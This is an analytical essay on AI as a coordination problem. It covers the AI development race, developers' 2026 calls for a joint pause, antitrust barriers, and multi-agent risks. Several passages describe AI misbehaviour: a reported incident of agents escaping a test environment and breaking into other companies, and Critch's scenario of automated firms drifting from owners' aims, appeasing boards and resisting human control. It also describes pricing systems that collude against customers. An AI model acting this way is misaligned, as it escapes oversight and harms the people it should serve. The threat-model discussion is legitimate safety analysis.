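Barnett based this picture on a model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford economist Jones. In the model, a planner decides for all of humanity how long to run an advanced AI. Each year of running it raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent but carries a small risk of killing everyone.

To compare the two, the planner needs to know what a year of life is worth. Jones uses a typical American figure of $250,000, which is about six times average yearly consumption. A 1 per cent risk of extinction then costs the equivalent of 6 per cent of consumption. That is less than the 10 per cent gain, so the planner runs the AI. A 2 per cent risk costs 12 per cent, so the planner never starts. In general, running the AI for another year is worthwhile if

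δ × v ≤ g,

where δ is the yearly risk, v is the value of a year of life in multiples of yearly consumption, and g is the growth rate.

If the risk is 1 per cent, the planner stops when v reaches 10. v rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and less need of extra money. How fast v rises depends on risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people consume more.

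| Risk aversion (γ) | Years the planner runs the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Jones made up the yearly risks of 1 and 2 per cent, and he offers the results as illustrations. In a second version of the model, people face the whole risk at once when they adopt the AI. With γ at 2, the planner accepts a risk of up to 4.9 per cent for faster growth. If the AI would also halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the limit rises to 29 per cent, because extra years of life don't lose their value as extra money does. With γ at 3 and no medical benefits, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of at most 2.6 per cent.

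So two governments that both put the risk at 15 per cent could disagree about whether to build, just because one of them expects AI to cure cancer. Barnett is right that such a dispute can look like a race. But "epistemic" describes only part of the dispute, because γ is a matter of preference as well as fact. With γ close to 1, the planner accepts a risk of 35 per cent for faster growth alone. Someone with that γ and someone with γ at 2 could agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether to accept a 20 per cent risk. Barnett later called the dispute a disagreement over both facts and values.

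Jones also notes that poorer people would be more willing to gamble. With γ at 2, an American with average consumption would accept a yearly risk of up to about 1.7 per cent for 10 per cent growth. By the same formula, someone with half as much consumption would accept 4 per cent, and someone with twice as much would accept less than 0.8 per cent. Because everyone has to live with the same risk, the pace that suits a rich country may be too slow for a poor one, which is a distributive conflict.

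The model gives the best pace for humanity as a whole and includes no rivals, so it can't show that rivalry is unimportant. Barnett's conclusion that companies choose roughly this pace depends on his further claim that each company bears a large share of both the danger and the benefits.

Jones also leaves out the possibility that safety research lowers the risk during a delay, though he acknowledges that delaying may then be best. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, extends the model in this direction and finds that a pause is sometimes optimal. Barnett himself thinks delay would mean giving up large benefits. In a separate argument against a pause, he compares it to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have held up progress on most other technologies.

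### Each developer's share of the danger

In replies that the forum collects as *All of CarlShulman's Comments + Replies*, Carl Shulman, a co-author of the 2016 race model, disputed the claim about shares. He argued that a developer deciding how fast to go counts only what it adds to the risk its rivals already create, not the whole risk to the world. It weighs that small addition against the large advantage of being slightly ahead.

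Suppose five companies each decide whether to skip a round of safety tests. A company that skips them takes a total of 0.5 in business from the other four, but adds 1 percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe in which each company would lose 20. The added risk gives the company an expected loss of 0.2, so it gains 0.3 overall by skipping. If all five skip the tests, the gains in business cancel out and each company has an expected loss of 1.

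Each company here counts its own destruction in full, as Barnett says it should, but ignores the expected loss of 0.8 that its choice imposes on the other four. The result depends on the numbers. If each company would lose 60 in a catastrophe, skipping the tests would bring it an expected loss of 0.6 and a gain of 0.5, so none of them would skip the tests.

Shulman thinks the gains from being ahead are large. A company whose models are a few months behind may lose money on every sale while its competitors earn margins of 50 per cent, so it may have to keep up to survive. Some leaders also fear what their rivals would do with AGI. Elon Musk helped to found and fund OpenAI partly because he was afraid of Google's leaders controlling AGI. The least worried developer raises the risk for all the others, and because each developer takes the existing risk as given, the others then have less reason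 to hold back. Disagreement about the danger and fear of rivals can therefore make each other worse.

Barnett replied that Musk was unusual and that most senior executives want ordinary things like profit and market share. He accepted that competition leads companies to take more risk and probably speeds up progress, but he doubted that it makes progress much faster than is best for society. Some pressures also slow progress down. For example, a politician who restricts AI gets the credit at home, while people all over the world share the losses from the delay.

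In reply to Barnett, Sharpe proposed an example in which two people both know that pushing a button has a 10 per cent chance of killing them both, and that whoever pushes it gets $1 million if they survive. In a simplified version, the button works only once, and if both reach for it, each is equally likely to get there first. If each values their own life at $6 million, each does better by reaching for the button whatever the other does, although both would prefer that nobody pushed it. At $12 million, each will leave the button alone if sure that the other will too, but will reach for it if sure that the other is about to. Two people can therefore face the same danger and agree on all the facts, yet still have reason to reach for the button.

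Towards the end of the exchange, Shulman conceded that he doesn't think most AI companies or governments would want a permanent ban even if they had no rivals. He wouldn't want one himself, although he puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more. But he thinks that without the competition, most leaders who expect to build AGI would want a year or two for safety testing first. Whether there is an alternative that everyone prefers therefore depends on whether the alternative is a permanent ban or a short delay. Barnett and Shulman may well both be right, since developers could want more time than their rivals allow them without wanting AI to stop.

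### When good information is enough

Grace's comparison with eating sand comes from a list of ways people coordinate without a treaty. She argues that no deep economic force would push anyone to build an AI that would probably destroy its builder. If people raced to build one because they misjudged the danger, that would be an information failure, and better evidence could end the race without any agreement.

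Like Barnett, Grace thinks the matter depends on what developers believe, but she leaves more room for them to be wrong. The comparison holds only if building is a bad bet even for someone whose rival is about to build. In her example from the last section, that required a risk of destruction above 90 per cent. Most people who worry about AI put the risk far lower, and at 10 or 20 per cent, a well-informed developer may still build because others will.

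Some of Grace's other examples fit moderate risks better. Many people think Victorian clothes look better than modern ones but don't wear them because nobody else does. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, even though these might make them more competitive and Grace knows of no explicit agreement between countries to avoid them. When someone in China edited babies' genes, he went to prison. A similar norm among AI researchers could slow development without changing anyone's estimate of the danger. It would have to withstand much stronger financial pressure than the norm against cloning did, since investors were already putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI by 2025.

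### A test of Barnett's view

Barnett made the testable prediction that if companies wanted everyone to slow down but felt forced to keep going, they would lobby for international limits while developing AI as fast as they could. As far as he knew in May 2025, no company was doing that.

| What a developer thinks | Does it call for everyone to slow down? | Does it slow down alone? |
|---|---|---|
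| The danger is small enough to accept | No | No |
| The danger is too great, whatever rivals do | Yes | Yes |
| The danger is too great, but falling behind is worse | Yes | No |

As the table shows, lobbying is evidence that a developer does not simply accept the danger, but it doesn't by itself show that the developer fears its rivals. Any sufficiently alarmed developer would want the others to slow down too. Distinguishing alarm from fear of rivals also requires looking at what the developer does alone.

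### What developers said in 2026

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a way to pause development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic had found that its Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of its code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors with little human oversight. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company as saying it expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers did the same and it could verify that they had.

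Taken at face value, the offer fits a developer that wants to slow down but is afraid to do it alone. A company that thought the danger acceptable would have no reason to make the offer, and one that thought the danger too great regardless of what its rivals did would already have stopped.

That summer, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the American government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios reports that the signatories, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording. He had also talked to White House officials about the need to slow down, which he thought was in everyone's interest.

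On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he argued that AI was advancing too fast for researchers to keep it safe, and proposed a three-step plan. One step was to give outside evaluators the same access to a company's models as its employees have. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* adds that he blamed commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom".

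Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier AI development and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Musk, who runs the rival developer SpaceXAI, replied, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the essay was headed in the right direction but its details needed work, and he linked it to his company's own proposal for an industry standards body. Satya Nadella, who heads Microsoft, backed independent auditors but also wanted to spread AI's benefits faster and warned against leaving control to a handful of organizations. The investor David Sacks was among those who questioned Amodei's motives.

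At least two leading companies were asking governments or competitors for joint restraint while continuing to develop AI, and their employees gave competition as the reason for continuing. This counts against Barnett's view, because it is roughly what he said one would see if Shulman were right.

Barnett's account still explains the timing better. Competition was already fierce in 2025, when he saw no such lobbying, but the evidence of danger grew over the following year. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly twenty years. In July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face. Altman called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". If developers' estimates of the risk rose, Jones's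 model predicts that they would want to go more slowly.

The same two explanations have been given for an earlier episode. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no company paused. Felstead attributes this to a lack of trust, since no company could be confident that the others would follow. Amodei's explanation is about risk. He says the models of that time weren't capable enough to act coherently in the world or to carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Both explanations may be true, but if Amodei's is, his company might not have paused in 2023 even with a guarantee that everyone else would.

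### Pausing alone

OpenAI briefly stopped training a model without waiting for an agreement. According to The Indian Express, it paused training of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, for a little over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group of users. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause.

In a strict prisoner's dilemma, no company pauses alone. The simplest explanation for OpenAI's doing so is that some of the danger fell on OpenAI itself. Suppose a two-week pause costs a company 1, while another escape would cost it 30 in lawsuits and lost customers. If the pause makes an escape 5 percentage points less likely, it saves the company 1.5 on average and is worth making whatever other companies do. A year-long pause might cost 26 and make an escape 20 points less likely, which saves the company only 6. The company would lose by the longer pause, even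 though the rest of the world might gain far more from it.

Short pauses of this kind resemble the cheapest emissions cuts in the climate example, which paid for themselves even if no other country acted. OpenAI's pause is good evidence that competition doesn't always force companies to go as fast as they can, but it gives little reason to expect a company to stop alone for long enough to fall behind its rivals.

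Anthropic thinks a long pause by one company would achieve little. In the passages Felstead quotes, the company says such a pause would change which company led without creating the wider deliberation that is missing, and that everyone could be less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. Shulman makes a similar argument about countries. He thinks that if the United States slowed down alone, China would close the gap, and both would have less time to spare for safety when AI became most dangerous.

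Another forum user, Larks, suggested three ways a pause by one country might not have this effect. The other country might get so far ahead that it had time to be careful. It might feel less hurried and pause as well. Or it might slow down because it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling its chips. Shulman thought the first two less likely and saw some truth in the third, but still expected the gap to shrink overall. Neither offered data. A pause could have a different effect between two American companies with similar products than between two countries that can't easily see each other's work.

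### What the statements are worth

A company gives up almost nothing by calling for a joint slowdown, so Robert Aumann's objection to messages in the minimum-effort game applies too. Even a company that intends to race may call for one, hoping that others will hold back. In the experiments with an uncertain climate threshold, players promised about twice as much as they delivered.

Statements that expose a company to checks are more credible. Once outside evaluators have the same access as employees, they can find out whether a company is doing what it promised, so Altman's and Amodei's commitments could embarrass them in a way that general agreement could not. But access only reveals a company's pace without limiting it. Anthropic's conditional offer requires nothing of the company until other developers accept it. The employees' letter is a little more convincing than a chief executive's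 statement, because many of the signatories presumably own shares in the companies whose progress they want to slow. But the signatories are self-selected, so 1,200 signatures are weak evidence of what most of their colleagues think.

Limits on AI could also benefit the companies that ask for them. In the last section's game between a frontrunner and a laggard, a joint pause helped the frontrunner and hurt the laggard. Strict safety rules may protect a leading company from smaller competitors who can't afford to comply, so Nadella's worry about a handful of organizations has some merit. A company that is behind may also support a slowdown, because a limit that restricts only frontier AI gives it time to catch up. Support for a slowdown from either kind of company is therefore not enough to show that the company is afraid.

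A company's self-interest in a proposal makes the proposal weaker evidence of how dangerous the company thinks AI is, but it doesn't make the proposal bad. In a stag hunt, everyone who wants the better equilibrium has a self-interested reason to want it. The company would give better evidence by supporting a limit that would make it lose its lead, or by pausing for a long time while competitors continued.

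### Agreements that may be illegal

Even companies that trusted one another and wanted to slow down together might hesitate to sign an agreement, because American law may forbid it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds automatically. Felstead explains that agreements between competitors to limit output are a classic example, and that a joint pause has the same form because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

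Safety may not be a sufficient legal defense for a joint slowdown. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic where the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. But before a company agreed to a slowdown, its lawyers would have to consider years of litigation, with possible triple damages and further suits from customers and individual states.

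The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until the danger is under control. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, and a great deal if they sign a contract. The risk is somewhere in between if each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor. The commitments, notifications, checks and penalties that would make a pause effective would also prove in court that the companies had an agreement.

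How much the law hinders the companies therefore depends on which game they are in. In a stag hunt, each could announce its own policy and pause once it saw the others do the same, without any contract. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would need penalties for cheating, which are the hardest part of an agreement to defend legally. The law also most hinders agreements among companies that distrust each other, because they most need formal checks.

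Amodei asked for antitrust waivers in his essay. Altman wrote the next day that companies needn't wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. The two men may have been thinking of different tasks. A company can let in evaluators and publish its safety standards without consulting its competitors, but Amodei's goal of coordinating the pace of development is harder to reach alone.

The American government could remove the obstacle with a law requiring developers to stop when their models reached specified capabilities, because obeying it would not be a conspiracy. In June 2026 Felstead saw no sign that Congress was about to pass such a law, although the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission were reviewing their guidance on collaboration between competitors. A national law would still leave foreign developers free to continue, and Axios reports that American policymakers and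 companies feared losing the lead to China if the United States slowed alone.

### What stops a few leaders from agreeing

In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) asked in April why a joint AI pause would be difficult. She pointed out that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei had all said that AI was a huge risk, and that they were rich, powerful and very good at getting things done. She asked whether anyone thought they couldn't work out how to verify a pause if all four wanted one. They would also need the leader of China, but she wondered whether anyone had established that reason and incentives wouldn't sway him, or that they had nothing he wanted.

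Five months later all four had publicly backed a slower pace, so it became harder to explain the lack of a joint slowdown by saying they didn't want one. One reason is that they don't fully control their companies. Chief executives depend on boards, investors and staff who expect rapid progress, and one who agreed to a long pause might lose their job. According to Axios, roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Many people outside the companies would therefore lose money if progress stopped, and they would not take part in talks among the four.

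The leaders also have to agree on the terms of a pause. Anthropic says a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides. It would need several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. People who all want to slow down can still disagree about these terms, because an immediate pause suits whoever is ahead.

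Each company may also believe that it is more careful than its competitors and should therefore stay ahead, a pattern Felstead describes. At most one of them can be right. An independent comparison of their safety work might correct the mistaken beliefs, but it would also give a company that scored well a stronger argument for keeping its lead.

Believing that an agreement is impossible can prevent one. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary hearing that developers generally don't believe stopping is possible, and that he thinks they are wrong. In the testimony, published by openparliament.ca, he also mentions the money to be made, the belief that somebody else will build it anyway, and that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity. He argues that governments could stop the race by cutting off the supply of computer chips. If he is right about what developers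 believe, they resemble the Saudi men who underestimated their neighbours' support for women working. The September statements may have helped correct this kind of misjudgment by showing each leader that the others were at least willing to endorse a slowdown in public. The statements are less reliable evidence of the leaders' views than an anonymous survey would be, because each leader knew that the others were watching.

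### Beliefs, incentives and trust

The evidence that beliefs about risk matter is fairly strong. Developers called for restraint after a series of alarming incidents, and OpenAI briefly paused after one of them. The evidence that competition matters is also good. Anthropic made its offer to slow down conditional on what others did, and the employees named competitive pressure as the obstacle. We can't tell from this evidence whether a joint slowdown would last. Each company might comply if it expected the others to, or it might cheat when it could get away with it.

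Outside evaluators could provide some evidence on that point by letting companies check one another's progress. If the companies then slow down, distrust was probably the main obstacle. If they still race, more trust won't help, and the reason must be what they stand to gain or how small they think the danger is. A penalty for going too fast could change companies' behaviour in either case, but companies that think the danger is small would oppose it, while those that fear their rivals should support it.

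## Economies run by many AI systems: whether the concept extends to loss of human control

Companies that merely use AI also compete with one another. Some researchers think this competition could cause people to lose control of the economy, even if every AI system did roughly what its owner wanted. Whether such a loss of control would be a coordination failure depends on how it would happen, and researchers disagree about that.

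### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a March 2021 essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, tells several versions of a story in which humanity dies out, though no single person or machine is responsible.

The first version begins with software that helps managers run their companies. It works so well that managers let it direct their staff, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies start trading with one another, because they make deals faster than people can. Critch calls this group the production web. Its companies cover materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing, so they no longer need anything from companies outside the group. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

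Goods become very cheap. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the payment records they would need for an audit. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just appeasing them. The companies are hard to sue because the law focuses on harm to consumers, who are getting bargains. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are pursuing the wrong goals, people depend on the factories for basic needs and can't get past the factories' defences. Production then slowly uses up or ruins the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

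In another version, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but some countries relax their rules to attract business, and the others follow or lose importance. Together, the two versions show who could have refused at each stage and what they would have lost by refusing.

| Stage | Who could refuse | Cost of refusing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Companies adopt the software | Any company | Business lost to automated competitors |
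| Automated companies trade among themselves | Any company in the web | Slower deals, and fewer of them |
| Governments try to regulate the web | Any government | Companies and exports lost to laxer countries |
| Many people depend on the web | Governments, by force | Civil war |
| The web can defend itself against everyone | Nobody | No refusal would work |

The story can end the same way even if its details change. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks automate instead of losing their customers. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, a process that continues regardless of who carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, so it can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member.

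Both definitions of coordination failure require a feasible alternative, and in the last row there isn't one. Even people who agreed and trusted one another completely couldn't stop the web. The fourth row is doubtful too, because people who live off the web would fight to keep it, making this a distributive conflict. If the story contains a coordination failure, it happens in the first three rows, when refusing together would still work and most people are enjoying the cheap goods.

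### Whether systems that served their owners would let it happen

Paul Christiano works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their users intend. In the discussion below Critch's essay, he objected that competition can't explain the essay's ending. Competition forces companies to produce efficiently and reinvest most of what they earn, but it doesn't determine how they use the proceeds. A company whose AI served its shareholders could be as automated as any other and still hand over the profits when they asked. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work to secure them. Its automated chief executive would see the disaster coming, explain it to the board and ask for help in avoiding it. For Christiano, the main mystery is why the shareholders fare so badly when the systems work for them.

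Christiano also thought that a company could look after people without losing to its competitors, because doing so costs relatively little. In his example, owners reinvest 99 per cent of their income on average, but one owner reinvests only 95 per cent and spends the rest on human needs. He estimated that this owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. Simple compound growth gives a fall of only about a third, which helps his argument. Either way, the owner would end up thousands of times richer.

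Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and that small losses compound. If each decision preserved 99.99 per cent of what the owners care about, a chain of 10,000 decisions would preserve about 37 per cent. This is a serious worry only if the errors build up and nobody corrects them, so Critch also explained why nobody would. In his account, the automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly for corrections. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without the meetings. The system warns that its decisions will drift from what the board wants, but the board goes ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement.

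Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to drop these meetings. A company that drops them takes 3 in business from its rival, but its own owners lose 2 from the drift.

| | Rival keeps the meetings | Rival drops them |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the meetings | 0, 0 | −3, 1 |
| Drop them | 1, −3 | −2, −2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an enforced agreement to keep the meetings would return both companies to 0. Better alignment would have the same result, because if the systems didn't drift, both companies would still drop the meetings but lose nothing by it. Critch later agreed that removing either the coordination failure or the alignment failure would make stories like his much less plausible.

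Christiano replied that the chief executive in this account is plainly misaligned, because a system that keeps its owners happy from day to day while moving further from what they want is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. So they disagree partly about what "misaligned" means. They also disagree about what researchers should do next. Critch wanted more of them to study how AI-using companies and countries could bargain with one another, whereas Christiano thought work on alignment was the easier way to reduce the same danger.

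Carl Shulman, who also argued with Barnett about the AI race, took Christiano's side. He argued that a few governments control a large part of the world economy, and that they regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction. If their AI advisers told them the truth, they would learn that unregulated AI was going to kill them and everyone else. Shulman expected them to respond as they have to the danger of nuclear war, which they have so far avoided, rather than as they have to climate change. He allowed that this could change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them.

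Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would race each other into extinction this century by gradually giving up control of their technology, and at most about a 3 per cent chance of a takeover by a single system. These are personal estimates, and neither side had data.

Christiano's view of the ending seems more convincing than Critch's. It is hard to imagine a system that serves its owners, even imperfectly, letting them run out of oxygen without warning them. Critch's account of the early stages is more convincing than his ending, because a board under pressure might well ignore a warning about drift, as boards ignore other warnings. Christiano doesn't dismiss this problem. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he said that people who distrusted AI might have no good way to opt out, since nothing else would get the work done as efficiently,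 and that this could be "a very hard coordination problem".

A week after Critch's essay, Christiano published a similar story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, in which society handles AI more competently than he expected and things still go badly. He described every machine in it as misaligned. Two stories with similar plots can therefore support different diagnoses, depending on which of the two failures the reader thinks people could more easily have fixed.

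### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of control that doesn't require any AI to seek power. Economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions can prosper without keeping people healthy, educated or content. A loss in one area also weakens people in the others. Companies that no longer need workers can still spend money to influence laws, and a government that no longer depends on workers' taxes has less reason to resist that influence.

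Competition speeds this up, as it does in the production web, but the argument depends more on people losing bargaining power. Suppose a hundred workers produce 100 a day for their employer. If they all strike, the employer loses 100 a day and has good reason to negotiate. Once machines can do 95 per cent of the work, the employer loses only 5 a day from the same strike, so the workers have much less bargaining power even if they are just as united. The difficulty in coordination problems is usually getting people to act together, but here people could act together and still lose because doing so no longer achieves much.

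Christiano's objection also applies to this argument. If people's AI advisers served their interests, the advisers would warn them of the danger while they still had votes and property, and could help them draft laws to protect both. Rival countries that feared falling behind could jointly design an AI whose top priority was to enforce a treaty between them, as American and Chinese AI systems do in the scenario *AI 2027*.

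That reply is stronger for people who own something. An honest adviser can tell a worker that automation will ruin their bargaining position, but it can't make the employer need them again, and the employer's AI may be serving the employer perfectly. If the owners of the machines keep control and live well while everyone else loses influence, there is no coordination failure, because the owners would be worse off if they prevented that outcome. There is a coordination failure if the owners eventually lose control too, and each would have accepted limits at the start if the others had. *Gradual Disempowerment* is mostly about the danger to humanity as a whole, but the mechanism it describes would also work, perhaps sooner, in a world where a few people came out ahead.

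### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) sorts the harms that many AI systems could do together by what the systems want and whether they cooperate. In miscoordination, they share a goal but fail to achieve it. In conflict, they have different goals and fail to cooperate. In collusion, they do cooperate, and somebody else suffers. (Tyran's use of "miscoordination" is different, since he means any failure to reach an equilibrium, whatever the players' goals.)

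In one experiment in that report, researchers trained language models on the road rules of different countries and had pairs of them make way for an emergency vehicle. Pairs trained on different rules failed more than three quarters of the time, compared with about one time in twenty for models without this training. The rules were incompatible, although each was good on its own.

Rules for bargaining can clash in the same way, and they are harder to standardize than rules of the road. Suppose a builder and a supplier can make a joint profit of 100, and their AI systems negotiate the split. The builder has paid three quarters of the costs. Its developers trained its system to treat a split in proportion to costs as fair, so it demands 75. The supplier's developers trained theirs to treat an equal split as fair, so it demands 50. Neither system accepts less. The demands add up to 125, so the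 companies make no deal and get nothing. Either system would have reached a deal in tests against a copy of itself.

Each system can either insist on its own rule or accept the other's. If both accept, they split the remaining 25. The builder's payoff is listed first.

| | Supplier insists on 50 | Supplier accepts 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Builder insists on 75 | 0, 0 | 75, 25 |
| Builder accepts 50 | 50, 50 | 62.5, 37.5 |

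When two companies' AI systems both refuse to give way and a deal fails, they are in a game of chicken. The failed deal is not an equilibrium, because either company would gain by giving way, so it isn't a coordination failure in the narrow sense. A human negotiator would probably notice the problem and try something else, but a system that can't change its rule will keep refusing until its developers retrain it, so a mistake that ought to be temporary can last.

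The developers could choose a common rule before they release the systems. They would all gain from having one but would disagree about which to choose, since in this example the choice moves 25 from one company to the other. Even a common rule may not be enough, because the systems can apply it differently. If both divide profits by contribution, and each estimates that its own side contributed 60 per cent, they will demand 120 per cent of the profits between them. Developers who could settle every such question in advance might as well release one system to act for both companies. The harder problem is to build a system that can deal with another system without prior information about its rules and beliefs.

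Critch illustrates conflict with a story about a "flash war". Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions and everyone dies. In a second version, human officers make the final decision, but the result is the same because they have public instructions to retaliate and act on false information from the system.

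Suppose two countries' systems each have a 1 per cent chance of a fatal false alarm every year. The chance of war within ten years is then about 18 per cent. Engineers who halved the error rate would reduce it to about 10 per cent without any agreement between the countries. An agreement to wait for confirmation before retaliating could reduce it further. If each country would wait provided it trusted the other to wait, the problem is a stag hunt. If one country hoped to win by striking first, the game would be different, because reassurance from its rival would not make that country safe to trust.

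In collusion, coordination succeeds but harms outsiders. Suppose two shops sell an item that costs them 6, and competition would hold the price at 7. Their pricing systems both charge 10, because each has learned that the other matches any cut at once. The shops are in the same position as the patient boat owners, who held back because cheating would end everyone's restraint, but here restraint costs every customer an extra 3 instead of saving the fish. Neither definition of coordination failure applies, because the systems have solved their coordination problem and ending the arrangement would make the shops worse off.

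Systems can also reach the same wrong answer without cooperating. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that many similar agents with a shared weakness can all fail at once, and that the people monitoring them can mistake this for genuine agreement. If five independent checkers each miss a certain flaw 10 per cent of the time, all five will miss it only once in 100,000 cases, but five copies of one checker may all miss it in one case out of ten. The company needs checkers that differ from one another, since better communication between copies that already agree wouldn't help.

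### AI risks that are not coordination failures

Several of the best-known dangers from AI can arise without competitors, or even a second AI system. A company with no rivals could release a system with the wrong goals because its engineers misunderstood what they had built. A terrorist could use AI to help make a weapon, and a perfectly obedient system makes that danger greater. There is no alternative that everybody prefers in this case, because the terrorist gets what they want.

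| Risk | Would AI that serves its users prevent it? | Would an agreement among the users prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Production web | Probably, though Critch has doubts | Yes, if it came early enough |
| Incompatible bargaining rules | Not by itself | Yes |
| Flash war | Only if the systems also judged alarms well | It would help, if both sides kept it |
| Price collusion | Not if the users profit from it | No, they would agree to continue |
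| One system with the wrong goals | Yes | Not needed |
| Deliberate misuse | No | No, the attacker would refuse |

One could reply that all six are coordination failures at a higher level, because society could have prevented them. Voters could have demanded inspections, governments could have agreed on rules, and companies could have shared what they knew about safety. On this view, a catastrophe shows that people failed to act together, since nearly everyone would rather have avoided it.

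Society's failure to prevent an AI disaster is sometimes a coordination failure. A safety test, like a large emissions cut, may cost more than it is worth to any one company but less than it is worth to all of them together. If nobody runs the test and a disaster follows, the companies' separate decisions are to blame, and the broad definition covers the case. But if the test would have paid for itself at a single company and none ran it, the companies misjudged the danger or were careless, and an agreement to share the cost wouldn't address either fault. A disaster could look the same from outside in both cases, so we can't tell which one occurred just from society's failure to prevent it.

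Christiano read Critch as suggesting that cooperation itself was the problem, and objected that in every such story people need to cooperate to solve some other problem. Critch said he didn't hold that view. He thought the problem was "failing to cooperate on alignment", and that solving it would take skill at both cooperation and alignment.

If every preventable AI disaster counts as a coordination failure, the term no longer distinguishes a fault that one company's engineers could repair from a problem that needs a treaty. It also no longer distinguishes an attacker, whom somebody has to stop, from a nervous rival who might only need reassurance. For the two shops, the term would wrongly suggest more coordination as the remedy, when their customers would be better off if it were harder for the pricing systems to coordinate.

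## The cases compared, and how widely the term should be used

This table shows the answers to the three questions for all eight cases, along with the main cause of harm in each and the kind of remedy that fits.

| Case | Alternative everyone prefers? | Each complies if all expect it? | Correct beliefs enough? | Main cause of harm | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-effort experiment | Yes | Yes | No | Doubt about the other players | Assurance |
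| Bank runs | Yes, if the bank is sound | Yes, but slight doubt can stop them | No | Doubt about other depositors, or losses already made | Deposit insurance, or new money if the bank is insolvent |
| Female genital cutting | Yes, for families who cut for the sake of marriage | Yes, for the same families | Only where conviction rests on a factual error | Expectations about marriage, and private conviction | Joint pledges for some families, persuasion for others |
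| Overfishing | Yes, if nobody loses by letting the fish recover | Not in one season, perhaps over many | No | Incentives | Enforced limits, with compensation where crews lose |
| Climate change | Only with compensation | Not between countries, unless they know where disaster begins | No | Free riding, and opposition from those who would lose | Penalties for staying out, and payments to the losers |
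| The race to build AI | Depends on the risk | Depends on the risk and on secrecy | Only if building is a bad bet whatever rivals do | Incentives or distrust | Enforcement or assurance |
| Calls for a joint AI slowdown | Perhaps a short delay, but not a permanent ban | Unknown | Partly | Competition, and disagreement about the danger | Outside evaluators, and better evidence about the danger |
| Economies run by AI systems | In the early stages, unless some owners gain | Usually not | No | Competition, and systems that drift from their owners' aims | Enforced agreements, and better alignment |

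Only the experiment gets plain answers, and there the researchers chose the payoffs.

Correct beliefs alone would solve almost none of the problems compared here. This is weak evidence about how often people suffer from simple mistakes, because writers seldom call a simple mistake a coordination failure. *A taxonomy of coordination problems*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, excludes vaccination because most people gain by getting vaccinated whatever others do, even if some of them believe otherwise.

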